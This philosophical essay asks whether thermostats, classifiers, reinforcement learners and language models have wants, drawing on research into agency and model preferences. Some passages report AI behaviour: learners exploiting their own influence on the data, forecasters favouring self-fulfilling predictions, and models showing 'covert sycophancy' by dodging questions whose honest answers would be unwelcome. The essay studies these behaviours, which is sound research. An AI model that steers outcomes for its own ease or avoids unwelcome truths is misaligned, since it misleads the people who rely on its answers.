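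Successful steering can also mislead researchers about a model's internal states. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) notes that edits with the same effect on behaviour need not correspond to a single internal state, and asks whether a vector that works recreates an activation the model would use by itself. Pushing a car sideways can make it turn, but doesn't show how the driver steers. In Gemma, the preference vector predicted choices best at layer 32 but steered them best at layer 23, so the researchers may not have changed quite the same thing they read.

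A decodable state is therefore a want only if the system uses it, and only if changing it changes the system's behaviour in the way a change of aim would. The philosopher Fred Dretske would add that the system must have learned to use it that way. A change of aim affects more than one choice. If Janet stops wanting mangoes and starts wanting pears, she will go to different shops and ask different questions. In Gilg and colleagues' main experiment, the model only had to begin one task or the other, and it ranked options for its own next piece of writing. A harder test would put the favoured task out of immediate reach, for example in a file that the model had to find and unlock. The vector would be functioning as a want if steering it one way made the model look for that file and steering it the other way made the model leave the file alone.

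## Where signal processing ends and goal-directed behaviour begins

A noise filter has internal states too, because it has to store recent readings in order to average them. But none of its stored numbers works as a want, as we can see from a very small filter that averages the last three readings:

y(t) = [x(t) + x(t−1) + x(t−2)] / 3

A filter that averages readings of 18, 21 and 18 outputs 19, whether that number appears on a screen, opens a valve or goes nowhere. The filter does *signal processing*, which means it turns inputs into outputs by a rule that does not depend on the outputs' effects. A goal-directed system produces the outputs it does partly because of their effects.

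### A filter in a heating loop

Suppose an engineer puts this filter between a jumpy temperature sensor and the heat-pump controller described earlier. The controller now closes half the gap between 20 degrees and the averaged temperature:

T(t+1) = T(t) + ½ · (20 − y(t))

If the room has been at 16 degrees for a while, the next temperatures are about 18, 19.7, 20.7, 21.0, 20.8, 20.3 and 20.0. The room overshoots because the average lags behind the true temperature, but it soon settles at 20.

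The filter's outputs now help to warm the room and so affect its own later inputs, but the filter still has no aim. If an electrician reversed the heat pump, the filter would receive different readings and average them in the same way, even as the room got colder. The loop as a whole still wants a warm room in the behavioural sense, as the controller did without the filter, but a part can be essential to a system that has an aim and have no aim itself.

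*Folk-Psychological Explanations* denies that even the loop has a genuine goal. Under its *unity condition*, we can ascribe a goal only if the goal unites behaviour that no single mechanical generalisation covers. One mechanical rule covers everything a thermostat does, and our loop's rule fits on one line. The condition is hard to apply to software, though, because a program's code is also a single rule that covers all its behaviour. If we exclude very long rules, we are again comparing the lengths of two descriptions, as Orseau, McGill and Legg did with agents and devices.

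### Dretske's account of action

Fred Dretske looked for the difference in how a system came to behave as it does. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, explains the idea with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The fall in temperature is the *triggering cause*. The *structuring cause* is whatever set up the thermostat to turn on the heater rather than the washing machine. In this case, a person wired it that way.

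For Dretske, a system acts when its own learning has done the wiring. An output of type B is an action if it results from an internal state of type R in the following way:

1. R correlates with some feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in R.
3. It learns this partly because R correlates with E.

A bird tries a red pellet, likes it, and from then on pecks whenever it sees another. A state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, and this state came to control the pecking because of that correlation. Dretske counts the state as a belief that red pellets are there. He identifies the desire with the bird's tendency to form such links when pecking produces a certain stimulus, such as a pleasant taste. A thermostat also has a state that correlates with cold, but it did not learn to turn on the heater, so it does not act.

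Ludwig objects that we don't need to know people's learning histories to explain what they do. If you became convinced that you had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain your behaviour by your reasons. He also points out that a belief rarely produces just one type of movement. Someone who thinks you have insulted them may hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. Dretske's account therefore fits the bird's behaviour better than ours.

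### AlexNet and the pandas

Butlin (2022) instead argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier that assigns probabilities to 1,000 categories. In training, AlexNet produces probabilities for each picture, and a training program uses the correct label to adjust the network's weights. Eventually some pattern of activity inside the network correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda". Training preserved the link between the pattern and the output because the pattern correlates with pandas, so AlexNet meets all three conditions.

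Butlin denies that AlexNet pursues anything. It has a function that it can perform well or badly, but so does a heart, and a heart is not an agent. A defender of Dretske could say that this only reports an intuition about AlexNet, but the way AlexNet was trained supports the intuition. Its training never took account of the effects of its labels in the world, so the network did not learn to choose labels for their effects.

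Butlin's repair depends on the difference between supervised learning and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the trainer supplies the correct output for each input, and the system's outputs do not affect which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward, but nobody tells it which output was correct. Its output also affects its next input, so it may have to give up some reward now to reach a situation where more is available.

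On Butlin's *instrumental view*, a system is an agent if and only if it selects outputs in response to inputs as a result of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. Sensitivity to instrumental value means that information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, and that the process works to promote a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode.

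### How credit passes back

*Q-learning*, a common method of reinforcement learning, shows how this works. The system stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action it calculates the *temporal-difference error*:

δ = R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the best action there according to its current estimates. The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards. The system then moves its old estimate part of the way toward the new one:

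Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · δ

A simulated mouse stands at a fork. If it goes left, it gets a crumb worth 1 and the run ends. If it goes right, it gets no immediate reward but reaches a lever that delivers cheese worth 10 when pressed. The table shows the estimates after successive runs in which the mouse happens to go right, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all estimates starting at zero.

| Run | Value of going right | Value of pressing the lever |
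|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Long run | 9 | 10 |

On the first run, the mouse learns only that pressing the lever is good. On the second, going right takes it to a situation it now values at 5, so δ = 0 + 0.9 · 5 − 0 = 4.5, and half of this is added to the estimate for going right. This passes credit for the cheese back to the earlier action. The mouse will now prefer going right to taking the crumb, although it was never told to go right or directly rewarded for doing so.

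If the lever stops working after the third run, the estimate for going right rises to 6.2 at first, because the lost reward has not yet affected it, and then falls. After six runs with the dead lever it is 0.81, so a mouse that knows the crumb is worth 1 will go left. The learning mouse therefore passes the adaptation test.

If we freeze the mouse's estimates after the third run, it will keep going right whether or not the cheese is there. Kenton and colleagues would no longer call it an agent, since it cannot adapt, but Butlin would, because the right kind of learning still explains its behaviour. Because his account relies on history, he accepts the surprising conclusions that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not yet be an agent, and that a network trained by supervised learning to copy the frozen mouse's every move would not be one either.

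The copy is the harder case for Butlin. It could end up with the same stored numbers as the mouse, and then their later behaviour would not distinguish them. The effects of going right also explain the copy's behaviour, since they explain the example it learned from. Butlin replies that the copy's own learning process was not sensitive to those effects. That is true of the behaviour's origin, but it is no reason to expect the two to behave differently when the lever breaks. To predict what a system will do, we should ask whether it can still adapt.

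### One-step problems

In a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines, a program chooses among levers that pay out at different rates. It can learn which lever pays best, but pulling one does not change the situation it faces next. Butlin concludes that programs built for such problems are not generally agents, because they don't exploit the effects of their outputs on later inputs.

This excludes too much. If one lever pays three coins and the other pays one, the program learns to pull the first because it pays more, and it will switch if someone swaps the payouts. The shaping condition requires only that outputs depend on what they lead to, whether that takes one step or several. Kenton and colleagues also count the mouse on the ice as an agent, though it made only one move per trial.

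Kenton and colleagues also find two agents in a one-step version of a common design called *actor-critic*. The critic estimates the reward for each possible action, and the actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. The action changes the state of the environment, which determines the reward. In their analysis, the actor aims only at a high estimate, and the critic only at an accurate one. Together, though, they steer the environment toward reward. An engineer who treated the actor as just a mechanism could wrongly conclude that nothing in the system was trying to influence the environment.

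But if we admit one-step learners, it becomes harder to keep AlexNet out. Suppose we train a classifier by reward, giving it 1 for the correct label y* and 0 for any other. The simple rule for learning from reward given earlier then changes the weights, on average, in the direction

Σ π(y | x) · r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) = π(y* | x) · ∇ log π(y* | x)

where the sum runs over all labels y. Ordinary supervised training uses ∇ log π(y* | x). For a given picture the two methods therefore push the weights in the same direction, by different amounts. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) makes a similar connection for language models, treating the standard measure of error in predicting text as a reward built into a decision process. So it can't be the learning rule alone that separates AlexNet from the lever-puller.

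The lever-puller's reward depends on what the lever delivers, whereas AlexNet's feedback depends only on whether its output matches a label someone has already written down. If a classifier's labels directed parcels onto trucks, and its reward were the number of parcels that reached the right address, the same network with the same learning rule would learn to choose labels for their effects. If someone then switched two of the trucks, it would learn to switch the labels too, even though they would no longer be true.

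### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Prediction seems to be a clear case of signal processing, but some predictions affect what they predict. Customers who learn of a bank's automated credit scores, for example, may change their finances to score better. Researchers call this *performative prediction*, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as a shift in the data that results from using a model.

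*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) simulates a program that forecasts company profits. Investors and customers react to the published forecast, so that

profit = 0.7 · (profit with no forecast) + 0.6 · forecast

Suppose a company would make 6 with no forecast, but makes 7.8 if the program forecasts 6. A simpler program that always forecasts the most recent profit would next forecast 7.8, and the company would make about 8.9, then 9.5. Profits would approach 10.5, the level at which the forecast and the profit match. This program raises the company's profit considerably, but not for any purpose, since it never compares forecasts by their effects. The remedy in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* is to train the program only on cases in which nobody sees its answer. It then learns to forecast 6, which is wrong once published because the company makes 7.8.

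*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) distinguishes a self-fulfilling forecast from the one with the best expected score. Suppose announcing a 50% chance of a bank run makes the chance 50%, and announcing 90% makes it 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, but the expected squared error of an accurate forecast p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. A forecaster minimizing expected error would therefore announce 90% and help cause the run. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is possible however forecasts influence events, but also that such predictions are often undesirable.

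Whether a real learner would exploit its influence depends on how it learns. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, gave learners two random numbers to predict, both centred on zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will not vary at the next step, so the learner can accept a slightly larger error now to avoid a larger one later. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never did this.

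The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often used the trick. The outer loop still ranked learners by prediction error, but it could favour those whose past outputs had made their present task easier. This supports Butlin's emphasis on whether the learning process is sensitive to later effects. It also shows that we can't rely on the name of the training method, because the learners inside the loop were still doing supervised learning.

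Another of their experiments shows that behaviour can be misleading evidence of such sensitivity. A program played a game against its own previous move, in which defecting always gained it half a point immediately and lost it a full point in the next round. The researchers set γ to zero, so the program should have ignored the next round and defected. In three of five runs, it cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. The program usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated after having cooperated, when rewards were higher. It learned from this correlation as if cooperating caused the higher rewards, which made it appear to be investing in its future.

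Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's investment went to another learner. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly normal levels in the simple tests, but it did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

A predictor could also begin to steer events without any such training. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) suggests that a model trained only on historical data might do so once it knows that its predictions can influence the outcome. This would be an awkward case for Butlin, because the aim would not come from learning about the effects of outputs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test for this in language models. Researchers would tell the model that people will try to do whatever it forecasts, ask it to predict their next experiment and its result, and check whether it favours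 simple experiments. They would then tell it that people will ignore the forecast, and compare the answers.

### Prediction first, reward afterwards

Developers typically train a language model to predict text before they train it with rewards. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) sets out the two stages mathematically. A *token* is a word or part of a word. For a prompt x and a text y, the first stage reduces the sum

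−Σ ln π(y_j | x, y_1, …, y_{j−1})

over all the tokens y_j of the text. At each position the model receives the real earlier tokens, whatever it predicted for them. Its outputs therefore have no effect on its next input, and Butlin concludes that a model with only this training is not an agent. When people later use it to write a paragraph, each output does become part of the next input, but the model never learned to exploit this.

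In the second stage, the model writes a whole answer and receives one reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. If the model begins a multiplication by splitting the numbers into tens and units, that opening gains credit when the final answer is correct, much as going right gained credit for the cheese.

Whether this meets Butlin's condition depends on what we count as one output. If each token is an output, an answer is an episode of many steps, because each token affects the next input. If the whole answer is one output, the episode has only one step. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes the older practice of training models on human preferences as a one-step problem. Butlin treats a translation program's whole sentence as its output, even if the program compares many possible sentences first. The number of steps depends on how we count outputs,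 which is another reason not to make agency depend on it. Either way, training selects the model's outputs for their consequences, at least up to the end of the answer.

*AgentGym-RL* (2025) trains a model to act over many turns. The model receives a new observation after each action and, at the end, a reward based on how much of the task it completed. This training meets Butlin's condition however we count outputs.

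The boundary between the two kinds of training is also less clear in practice than in textbooks. In a method called STaR, the model writes answers, a program discards those that earned no reward, and the model learns to predict the rest. The learning rule is ordinary text prediction, as in supervised learning, but the text is selected for its results. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead has a model reason about which token comes next and rewards it if it is right. The task is still prediction, as is usual in supervised learning, but the training favours reasoning that leads to correct predictions.

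### Does agency require a changing rule?

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, try to draw the line without mentioning goals. They sort systems into three classes by how each system's processing of input changes over time. Let I be the input, R the response and ε random noise.

- *Class I* systems have no memory and only scale or shift their input: R(t) = α(t) · I(t) + ε(t), where α does not depend on the input.
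- *Class II* systems can transform their input in other ways and may have a memory, but the transformation T is fixed: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t).
- *Class III* systems also change the transformation as they go: R(t) = T_t[I(t)] + ε(t), with T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R(t)).

They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. Our three-step filter belongs in Class II because it remembers two earlier readings and always averages in the same way.

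To illustrate the classes, Kagan and colleagues simulate a switch, a *memristor* (an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current or voltage it has already experienced) and a memristor that also adjusts its own sensitivity. Only the last gradually changes how strongly it responds to the same kind of input. They call the switch a thermostat, but it changes on a fixed timer regardless of its input, whereas a useful thermostat responds to temperature. They also list on/off thermostats as examples of Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats as examples of Class II, although these are two names for the same kind of controller.

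A deeper problem is that the border between Classes II and III depends on what we call memory and what we call a rule. An ordinary memristor's resistance changes with its history, and Kagan and colleagues count this as memory because a fixed law governs the change. But a fixed law also governs the sensitivity of the adjusting memristor, so if we call that sensitivity part of its memory, it moves down to Class II. They place recurrent neural networks in Class III, but a recurrent network with frozen weights has a changing memory and a fixed rule, like the ordinary memristor. They reject Abel and colleagues' claim that agency depends on a frame of reference, because agency would then not be an objective feature of a system, but their own classes depend on a similar choice.

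Even if we settle that choice, the condition does not seem necessary. A chess program that searches ahead using rules and values its programmers supplied can choose every move for where it leads without changing how it chooses. Butlin would also exclude this program, because it has not learned anything. But we would then need an independent argument that agents must learn, and Kagan and colleagues do not give one. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite result by defining agency as the ability to model what would happen if one acted in various ways. The chess program has this ability, but our simulated mouse does not, because it stores values without modelling what follows from its actions.

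Kagan and colleagues' equation for Class III also omits the effects of the system's response, which matter most for the shaping condition. The function G depends on the response itself. A noise filter that averages over more readings whenever its output fluctuates too much would therefore belong in Class III, even though it would do the same whatever its output controlled. The hierarchy is useful for describing memory and adaptation, but we can't use it to detect agents or to rule them out.

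### The six cases compared

In the table, we apply four tests to each of the six systems introduced at the start: whether its behaviour is best predicted from its aims, whether it corrects its course through feedback, whether it would adapt if its outputs had different effects, and whether it has an internal state that works as a want.

| System | Prediction by aims | Feedback | Adaptation | Internal state |
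|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | no | no, except in a hollow it rolls back into | no | no |
| Thermostat | borderline | yes | no | a very simple one, its setting |
| Noise filter | no | only as part of a loop | no | no |
| Image classifier | yes for its labels, no for their effects | no | no | represents pictures but ranks no outcomes |
| Game-playing program (Stockfish) | yes | yes, since each new position reflects its last move | not by itself | yes, its values for positions |
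| Language model | often | yes, when results return to it as text | sometimes, within a conversation | some evidence |

The filter by itself fails all four tests, and so does the rock, except in the special case of the hollow. The classifier passes only the prediction test, and only if we count a correct label as an outcome.

The thermostat and Stockfish both do worse on adaptation than on feedback, but for different reasons. The thermostat's rule happens to suit its heater, but nothing in the thermostat represents what heating does. Stockfish does represent the effects of its moves. If tournament organisers changed how knights move, Stockfish would go on planning with the old rules, but a programmer could correct those rules without changing its values, and it would then pursue checkmate in the new game. Stockfish has a reason to respond to the change but no way to learn about it, so its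 failure to adapt isn't evidence that it has no aim on the board.

Whether a language model's behaviour counts as goal-directed depends on the setup around it. A model that writes one reply and then stops gets no feedback on what the reply did, while the same model controlling a heat pump gets a temperature reading after every command.

### A boundary with a zero point

Butlin distinguishes sharply between agents and other systems, but he also says that a reinforcement learner becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does. These claims are compatible if some systems have no sensitivity to outcomes at all and the rest have it to different degrees.

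We can see this in the simulated mouse by changing γ. In the long run, going right is worth 10γ, while the crumb is always worth 1. If γ is zero, going right is worth nothing, and the mouse takes the crumb however much cheese is behind the lever. If γ is 0.05, going right is worth 0.5, and the mouse still takes the crumb. In ordinary runs we could not tell these two mice apart. But if we raised the cheese from 10 to 30, going right would be worth 1.5 to the second mouse, and it would learn to go to the lever.

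The boundary therefore lies at zero sensitivity, not at the point where behaviour visibly changes, which is γ = 0.1 for the original cheese. Even the mouse with γ = 0 is more than a signal processor, because it still chooses the crumb for the reward. The three-step filter has zero sensitivity to every outcome, because changing what its output brings about would not change how it averages. Above zero, systems differ in how many outcomes affect their choices, how far ahead those outcomes can lie, and how large a change in circumstances they can handle. None of these has a threshold at which wanting begins, so whether we call a system an agent or a device often depends on how much sensitivity we need for our purpose.

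## Do language models want anything?

The phrase "language model" can refer to three things, and one may want something that the others don't. The *network* is the trained program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *character* is the speaker portrayed in the resulting text, such as an assistant with a name and a manner. The *agent* is the network together with whatever developers have connected to it, such as a memory, a web browser or the ability to run code.

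A language model can write a scene in which a miser and a spendthrift argue over a restaurant bill. One network produces both speeches, but we wouldn't conclude that it wants both to save money and to order more wine. Some researchers think the assistant is another such character. On this view, the network predicts what a certain kind of speaker would say next, and any wants belong to that speaker, as ambition belongs to Macbeth. Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommended in 2023 that we describe chatbots as playing roles.

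When a language model plays a character, the character's wants can have real effects. If a developer has a model play a buyer who wants a low price, and passes its messages to real sellers, the model will press for a low price and adjust its messages to what the sellers say. The resulting agent wants a low price in the behavioural sense, even if the buyer is fictional. An actor playing Macbeth has wants of his own, which stop him from killing the actor who plays Duncan, but a network may have no wants beyond its character's.

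The role-playing view is stronger against claims about felt desire, since a system can describe a thirsty person convincingly without feeling thirst. Wanting as an inner state depends on whether anything in the agent represents the character's aim and controls the output. One candidate is the preference vector that Gilg and colleagues found in Gemma. It changed with the model's instructions, which suggests that a network can take on the aims of many characters without having a fixed set of its own.

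### Libraries and librarians

On another view, language models have no wants at all. The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes them as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view *bibliotechnism* and defend it against the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before. They imagine a simple program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, and its meaning comes from the people who wrote the original words.

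Lederman and Mahowald think invented names are a harder problem for bibliotechnism. A model can make up a new name for a new thing and go on using it. The name cannot have got its reference from the training text, because nobody there used it for that thing. Its reference would be easy to explain if the model had beliefs, desires and intentions. According to *interpretationism*, the view of Dennett and Davidson, a system has such states if and only if they explain its behaviour well. If this view is right, invented names are evidence that models have them.

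Interpretationism does not require consciousness, so this argument applies to wanting in the behavioural sense. But it supports the claim that models have beliefs more strongly than the claim that they have desires. To use a new name consistently, a model has to keep track of what the name stands for, but it does not have to prefer one outcome to another.

### Stable dispositions to act

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein say they think there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations of the world. For example, researchers trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board, and could then read the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein consider it an open question whether models have stable dispositions to act, which beliefs and desires also require.

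They don't think it matters much that a model's only actions may be pieces of text, because a person who could act only by typing could still want things. And coding agents break a task into parts, write programs across several files, run tests and change their plans when the tests fail. An interpretationist would naturally say that such an agent wants to satisfy the user's specification.

Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution: the user supplies the agent's goal, each session starts with no memory of the last, and training may produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. The first two seem weak, since an employee can come to want what a manager asks for, and a person with severe amnesia can still want lunch. The third is more serious. If pretraining, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence the output separately, there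 may be no single preference ranking behind it.

They think instability may be the greatest threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. A small change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that a model could want to win at chess in one conversation and have no interest in chess in the next. Or a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied behaviour.

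The first reply is plausible for long tasks, but it limits what we can infer from an experiment, since a want found in one conversation may be absent from the next. The second reply may be trivial, because almost any helpful answer fits the goal of pleasing the user. To support it, we would need cases where the answer that pleases the user differs from the one the model's other habits would produce.

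### Agents with written goals

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more confident, because they consider agents like the party planner in Smallville, whose program stores its goals as text. They argue that such an agent has desires on nearly every leading theory, including the action-based theory and interpretationism. Some philosophers add that a desire directs attention, and an agent's goals in Smallville do this, because the program uses them to determine whether the agent attends to something new.

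Theories that tie desire to feeling are the main exception. On the *hedonic theory*, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be true, so an agent that felt nothing would have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone might act from duty without pleasure, and that we could know visiting aliens had desires without being sure they were conscious.

If someone replaced the party planner's written goal with one about a chess tournament, the same network would presumably start inviting people to play chess. This suggests that the desire for the party belongs to the whole agent rather than to the network. The evidence for a lasting disposition is weaker, because nobody in Smallville tried to stop the party. An ordinary chatbot has no file listing what it wants, so researchers have to use experiments to look for its preferences.

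### Twenty models choose their work

In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. But the models never faced the consequences of their answers. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tried to find out what models choose when they have to do what they have chosen. They tested 20 models from ten companies in three ways:

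- *Short or long.* The model chose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other, and then completed it. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors.
- *Questions.* The model chose which of two questions to answer. Most came from the website Quora. The researchers wrote others by letting models write whatever they liked and working out what question might have prompted each piece. They called these "leisure" questions.
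- *Jobs.* The model chose between two pieces of professional work from different industries and began on one. The researchers cut it off after 300 tokens, but it did not know this when choosing.

Models usually chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks of the same length. The difference grew with capability, especially among models that always reason before answering (a correlation of 0.83). Nearly every model liked leisure questions best. Product recommendations and ethical judgements ranked low for all 20 models. Among the jobs, professional, scientific and technical work ranked highest and real estate lowest, though the models agreed less about jobs than about questions.

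Wang and colleagues report the strength of a preference on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. If two options differ by d points, the chance of choosing the higher one is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a gap of 600 points, typical of the distance between a model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question, means a 97% chance. The table applies the formula to some features of questions. The last column gives the chance that a model would choose a question with the feature over one at the reference level for that feature but otherwise alike.

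| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| An answer carries a high risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| The question is obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call the third effect *covert sycophancy*, in which the model avoids telling people what they don't want to hear by choosing a different question. They also argue that training does not easily explain many of these preferences, since companies have good reason to want models that will do tedious work.

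The leisure result may simply reflect which answers come most readily to models. The researchers derived the leisure questions from what models write when left alone, so the questions call for text that models are already likely to produce. Choosing them for that reason would still be a stable preference, but one about the model's own output. The experiments do show that models rank tasks consistently enough for us to predict their choices. They don't show that models steer toward an outcome despite obstacles, and Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models feel anything.

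### First place and second place

The order of the options also strongly affected some models' choices. On the jobs, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 Elo points, which makes it about 257 times as likely to be chosen as the second when the two are otherwise equally attractive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by 639 points, or about 40 to 1. The bias averaged 417 points for models that answered without reasoning and 101 for the rest. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and removed its effect from their Elo scores, but the bias complicates their finding that more capable models have more coherent preferences.

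They measured incoherence by how often a model's pairwise choices among three options formed a cycle, as the stamp collector's did. But a model that always takes the option presented first would also form cycles, even if it had no preference among the tasks. If the order of each pair is random, its three choices are random too, and two of the eight possible results are cycles, so it would form one a quarter of the time.

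Across all 20 models, cycles among questions became rarer as capability rose (a correlation of −0.67). Without the models that had strong position biases, the correlation was still −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for jobs, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures, because choices that cycle are incoherent whatever the reason. That is reasonable for judging whether someone could exploit a model. But a model that chooses only by the order of the options has no ranking of tasks, so its cycles should not count as evidence of a confused ranking.

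Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a milder form of the same problem. They asked twelve models to choose between investments, for instance one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%. The model had to answer with one letter. A network computes a score u for each possible token, called a *logit*, and chooses among them with probability

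P(i) = exp(u_i / τ) / Σ exp(u_j / τ)

where τ, the *temperature*, sets how random the choice is. If the logit for A is one higher than the logit for B and no other token has a real chance, the model chooses A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5.

Buchanan and Foster prove that this is equivalent to adding random noise to each logit and choosing the highest total. Economists often model people's choices the same way, with utilities in place of logits. But the same equation describes how a model completes "the cat sat on the", so the proof alone gives us no more reason to think the model wants anything than the made-up utility function gave us for the twitching robot. Buchanan and Foster therefore test whether the logits behave like a stable preference over investments.

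In some respects, language models do want things. The twelve models almost always ranked investments transitively and preferred a higher return at the same risk. All were averse to risk, though to different degrees. But moving an investment to another place in the list could change its score, and adding a third option that was clearly worse could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. The order of preference stayed fairly stable despite these changes in strength, which affected choices mainly when two options were close.

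Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to particular levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. If training can set a preference this precisely, the preference is at least a real regularity in the model's behavior.

### Several rankings in one network

A model that contradicts itself might have one ranking and express it unreliably, or it might have several. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, explain the difference with an old paradox about voting. Suppose a model answers each question from one of three rankings, chosen at random:

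- A above B above C
- B above C above A
- C above A above B

Suppose a language model answers each question using one of three rankings, picked at random with equal probability: A > B > C, B > C > A, or C > A > B. It will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each. Each ranking is consistent, but together they produce a cycle. A single ranking with random noise cannot do this, because if it leads the model to choose A over B and B over C two thirds of the time each, it must also lead it to choose A over C at least that often.

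Chawla and colleagues looked for such patterns in seven models whose weights are public. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes, and people a runaway car might kill. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. For nearly every model and task, the researchers could reject the hypothesis that the choices came from one noisy ranking, even after controlling for wording and order. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did.

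To count the rankings in a mixture, they use

k = exp(−Σ π_i · ln π_i)

where π_i is the share of choices that come from ranking i. Two equally common rankings give k = 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. On the car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 4.89, human respondents 2.57 and Gemma 4 31B 1.00. On jokes, Gemma 4 31B scored 3.12.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model is a "parliament of thoughts", made up of the conflicting values of the people whose writing it was trained on.

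Conflicting values cannot explain all of the results, however. OLMo 3 7B scored 4.86 when comparing cities by population, which is a matter of fact. Its rankings there must reflect different guesses or rules of thumb, and so may some of the rankings behind moral choices. The highest counts are also uncertain, because the method became less accurate with five rankings in tests on artificial data.

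Guesses about facts can distort any attempt to infer preferences from choices, as Sam's mouthful of wasabi did. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, deal with this by asking the model for its probabilities as well as its decision, and then finding the costs that would best justify the decision. Suppose a model recommends treating an infection whenever it puts the probability of one at 20% or more. At exactly 20% the two options should seem equally bad, so

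0.2 · cost of a missed infection = 0.8 · cost of needless treatment

and the model is acting as if a missed infection were four times as bad. According to Wang and colleagues, this method revealed only moderate coherence in models' choices.

Preferences inferred in one setting may also fail to predict behaviour in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses models' answers to separate questions to predict how they would play the final round of several games. A final round requires no planning ahead, so poor planning could not explain a mismatch. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

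### Preferred rewards and better work

A ranking meets the preference condition, but to meet the shaping condition it must also affect what the model does. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to compare 72 possible donation recipients, then looked for effects of these preferences in separate conversations.

When a user asked which of two recipients to give to, the models' recommendations closely matched their own preference rankings, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. The models were also more likely to refuse to advise when they ranked the recipients low. But "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are similar questions, so a model could answer both from the same associations without trying to bring about any outcome.

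Slama and colleagues told language models that correct answers on a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, at best rising from 88.9% to 89.5%. One tended to do worse, and two showed no clear effect. On longer tasks that required tools, the researchers found no effect, though they had too few trials to detect a small one. They suggest that training to be helpful may outweigh the preferences, or that the preferences are only learned associations. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so the results don't show what a model would do if it had time to think about the reward.

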